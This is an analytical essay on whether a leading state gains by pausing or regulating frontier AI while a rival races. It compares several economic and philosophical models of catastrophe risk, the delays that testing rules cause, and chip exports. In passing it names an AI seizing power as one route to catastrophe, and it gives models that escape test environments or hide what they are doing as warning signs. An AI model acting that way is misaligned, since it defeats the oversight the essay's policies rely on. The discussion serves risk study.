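In this model, if both states race, the chance of disaster is 15% in every case. A clear leader can remove more than half of that risk by pausing on its own, because it will probably still win, and win safely. A follower that pauses removes almost none of it, because its careless rival was going to win anyway. The leading state can therefore do the most for its own people by pausing. The American government says it leads China by a lot, which makes it harder for it to use the race as a defence for weak regulation.

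A pause is easier to sustain if the rival pauses too. Two equal states both do better by pausing together if the harm from a disaster is at least 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to match the other's choice, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause. If uncertainty about whether greater capability will decide the race is 0.2 instead of 0.1, an equal state should pause even alone once the harm reaches 2.2. A smaller prize for winning also makes pausing more attractive.

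Some of the assumptions favour this conclusion. In the model, a pause makes the pausing state's system perfectly safe, and that state can still finish first, which is hard to imagine if it has stopped development. The 15% figure is a judgment based on surveys of experts. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that companies can build it safely. The algebra doesn't depend on the institute's position, but the institute has a stake in the answer. The model also has no option between racing and a complete pause, so it is of little use for judging compulsory testing.

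Timing explains part of the disagreement with Tan. In a RAND Corporation model, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon also found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the model describes states that haven't started racing, and that once a race is under way a state must expect its rival to keep racing. This reply is fair only if the rival is close enough to deploy soon, because a state that is far ahead still has time to be careful.

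*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (September 2026), deals with timing more directly, but it models firms instead of states. Two firms can speed up or pause at any moment, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge, both firms run a risk of disaster, which grows or stays the same as the gap widens. If the leader pauses, the follower can catch up, but the frontier doesn't move until it does. Pausing therefore reduces the danger, which it cannot do in Tan's model.

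The result depends on how quickly racing brings disaster. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, mutual restraint is stable and permanent racing is not. In between, both outcomes are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, restraint becomes possible once the risk measure reaches 0.5, and permanent racing stops being stable above 1. With the risk at 0.9 and a rival that races forever, a slightly leading firm earns 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep the race going, so a modest error in the inputs could reverse the answer.

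Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its best models for a long time can build a large lead before its rival notices. A rule that made American companies disclose what they have built internally might therefore help them restrain one another. Disclosure could have a similar effect between the United States and China only if China disclosed too. When the risk is high enough, restraint remains possible even if rivals take a long time to notice each other's new models.

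The two economists mention in a footnote that their results might also apply to the United States and China. Applying them to states requires caution because the firms in their model care only about profit. A government should also count the deaths a disaster would cause, which makes restraint more attractive. But unlike a firm, it may fear attack by its rival, which makes restraint less attractive.

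A model of firms can also mislead if someone uses it to argue that a state can't act alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three competing laboratories that take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint interests would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. But a government can bind every laboratory on its territory. So the difficulty a single American company faces in slowing down alone is a reason for an American law, unless foreign rivals undo the benefit.

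### When the rival keeps racing

Li Gan, the economist who built that model, has also studied what happens if a leading state adopts rules while its rival continues at full speed. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

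If both states race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80%. The leader's choice of rule changes it a great deal:

| What the leader does while its rival races | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races too | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves its research effort into safety | 29% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of its computing power and gives 25% to safety | 41% |
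| Slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% |
| Lets its researchers use only models that are some months old | 87% |

The risk ceiling and the rule about older models both make the leader's own systems safer. Without a rival, they would cut the leader's risk from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively. With a rival, they backfire because they slow the leader late in development, which gives the careless follower time to draw level when systems are most dangerous. A pause followed by full speed does better, because the leader gains a year of safety research and then moves quickly through the most dangerous stage. A sensible-looking safety rule can therefore make a state's own people less safe.

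These percentages are results from a scenario, not forecasts. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one finishes. That could happen if the winner used its AI to prevent disasters everywhere, but it might not. Without this assumption, a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe instead of 7%, because the follower still has to pass through its own dangerous period.

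The table also leaves out the harm a rival might do with its lead. By the end of the 12-month pause the follower has just caught up, so a government that fears a Chinese lead would find that pause much less attractive than it looks from the 29% figure alone. If better security halved the rate at which the leader's knowledge spreads, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up. The leader could then pause for longer, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 18%.

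### How much speed do safety rules cost?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that America had ten times as much AI computing power as China, which he considered worth a lead of one to two years. He then looked at the rules American legislators were discussing, which would require large companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help with mass killing, and report dangerous results.

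Alexander guessed that a large company might spend $25 million on such tests, about a thousandth of a future model's $25 billion training cost. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from delay, staff and complexity, and suggested 1% of training costs instead. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and technology that tracks where chips are. On these figures, America's advantage would fall from 10 times China's computing power to about 9.8 times.

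If each doubling of computing power corresponds to the same amount of time, that loss causes a delay of only three to six days. Gan gets a similar result by a different method. In Gan's model, moving one percentage point of a laboratory's computing power out of capability research causes a delay of about three days. Even halving the share that goes to this research, from 50% to 25%, causes a delay of only four months, because computing power keeps growing.

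Alexander's estimate rests partly on informal guesses by a few people at AI companies, and it converts delay into money, although a company can't always buy back lost time. If a test holds up a release for 30 days, the delay is about a seventh of the seven-month average gap between the best American and Chinese models, and far more than six days. But delaying a release doesn't necessarily delay research, since a company can train its next model while testers examine the current one. The 30 days would matter most if the law also forbade the company to use the model internally.

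He also considered only light rules. He set aside a pause, saying that most of its supporters want an international one, so his figures can't show that a long American pause would do little to reduce the American lead. And he wrote before Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which may have reduced that lead.

Even so, his comparison with chip exports is useful. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Selling China a better chip, as was then under discussion, would cut the advantage to about twofold. Even if Alexander's estimate of the cost of safety rules were ten times too low, the rules would still reduce America's advantage by much less than those sales would. A government that permits such sales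 while rejecting testing because of the race needs to explain why it accepts the larger loss but not the smaller one.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that nobody knows yet whether safety rules would slow America relative to China at all. California's SB 53, for example, makes large developers describe how they protect their models from theft. Chip tracking would make smuggling harder. A modest law might also prevent an accident that would lead frightened politicians to pass a much stricter one. These benefits are plausible, but Alexander doesn't estimate their size, so they are more a reason to doubt that the rules would slow America much than evidence that they would help it against China.

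### The argument against racing, and a rival that races anyway

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a state's own interest even if that state is likely to win. They grant much of what supporters of racing believe, including that companies may build AGI soon, but list five ways it could lead to catastrophe. An AI could seize power. People could use an obedient AI to do so. A frightened rival could start a war to prevent it. A series of smaller shocks could overwhelm society. Or people could gradually hand over control to AI because everyone who refuses falls behind.

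If engineers learned to make AI do what its makers want, that would solve only the first of these problems. The others need laws, agreements and institutions, which take time to build. Racing also makes the technical problem harder. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. A government also gains little from testing a model for dangerous abilities if it is unwilling to stop the model's release.

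Racing could make nuclear war more likely too. Better AI could help a state find its enemy's submarines and missiles, so the enemy might fire early for fear of losing them. Rendall and colleagues add that a state falling behind might let machines decide when to launch, and point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. They also note that AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger. If restraint makes such a war less likely, that alone could make people safer.

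Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their view in a table of payoffs. The numbers show only which outcomes are better for a state, not by how much:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 1 |

Supporters of racing would change the 3 in the bottom left to a 4, because they think a lone racer gains world domination. They would also change the 1 in the bottom right to a 2. Racing would then be better whatever the rival does. With the numbers in the table, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

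The best reply comes from the right-hand column, where the rival races anyway. There the state still does better by racing, getting 1 rather than 0. Most of the danger from a race would exist whatever the state did, and holding back would only make the rival's victory more likely. The two philosophers acknowledge this problem and take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They answer that no rival is certain to race, and that a state makes its rival less likely to race by holding back.

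In July 2025 they could point out that governments were putting little money into the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that companies gave many models away. Some of this evidence is weaker now that an American president says that whoever wins AI wins. But in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. They recommended that the United States seek cooperation and also make its own AI safer without waiting for an agreement.

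In a footnote, the philosophers also raise the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than living under a dominant rival. The payoff when both race could then fall well below 0, but the payoff for holding back would also have to fall, because a rival that races alone can cause extinction too. Restraint is the better choice only if the state's own laboratories would have added enough danger to outweigh what its people lose from a greater chance of a rival lead. *Against racing to AGI* gives good reasons to think that this danger is large, but doesn't measure it.

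### What would settle the answer

The delay caused by a testing rule is the easiest part to measure. A government could record when a company finished training a model, how long the tests took, when it released the model, and whether its researchers had to stop work in the meantime. After a few releases, officials would know whether the rule added days or months. They could also check whether the company would have waited anyway, for instance to fix faults or prepare its marketing.

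Measuring how much a rule reduces danger from a state's own systems is harder. For misuse, outside testers could compare how often they get past a model's safeguards before and after the rule takes effect. For loss of control, governments can't count catastrophes, so the best they can do is count warning signs, such as models that escape from test environments or hide what they are doing. Nobody knows how closely these signs track the chance of a disaster, so a fall in their number does not show an equal fall in risk.

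A government also needs to know how its rival would respond. Gan's figure of 81% for the follower's dependence on the leader is based on assumptions about how far behind the follower is and how long it would take to catch up. Researchers could test it by checking whether Chinese companies slow down when American companies delay a release, stop publishing a method or block accounts that copy their models. If they do, American restraint gains more time than the visible gap suggests. It would matter just as much whether Chinese companies spend less on safety when they see a chance to overtake.

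The chance that a rival would use its lead to do great harm may never be measurable. Intelligence agencies can study a rival's intentions, and exercises can test how well hospitals and power grids withstand an attack by a more advanced model, but any estimate will still be a judgment. A government can at least work out how high that chance would have to be before a particular rule did more harm than good. Suppose that a duty to report accidents lowered the risk from a state's own systems by 0.5 percentage points, raised the risk from the rival's by 0.1 and made a rival lead 0.2 points more likely. The break-even chance would be the net reduction of 0.4 points divided by 0.2, or 200%. Since no chance can exceed 100%, the duty would make people safer even if a rival lead were certain to end in disaster.
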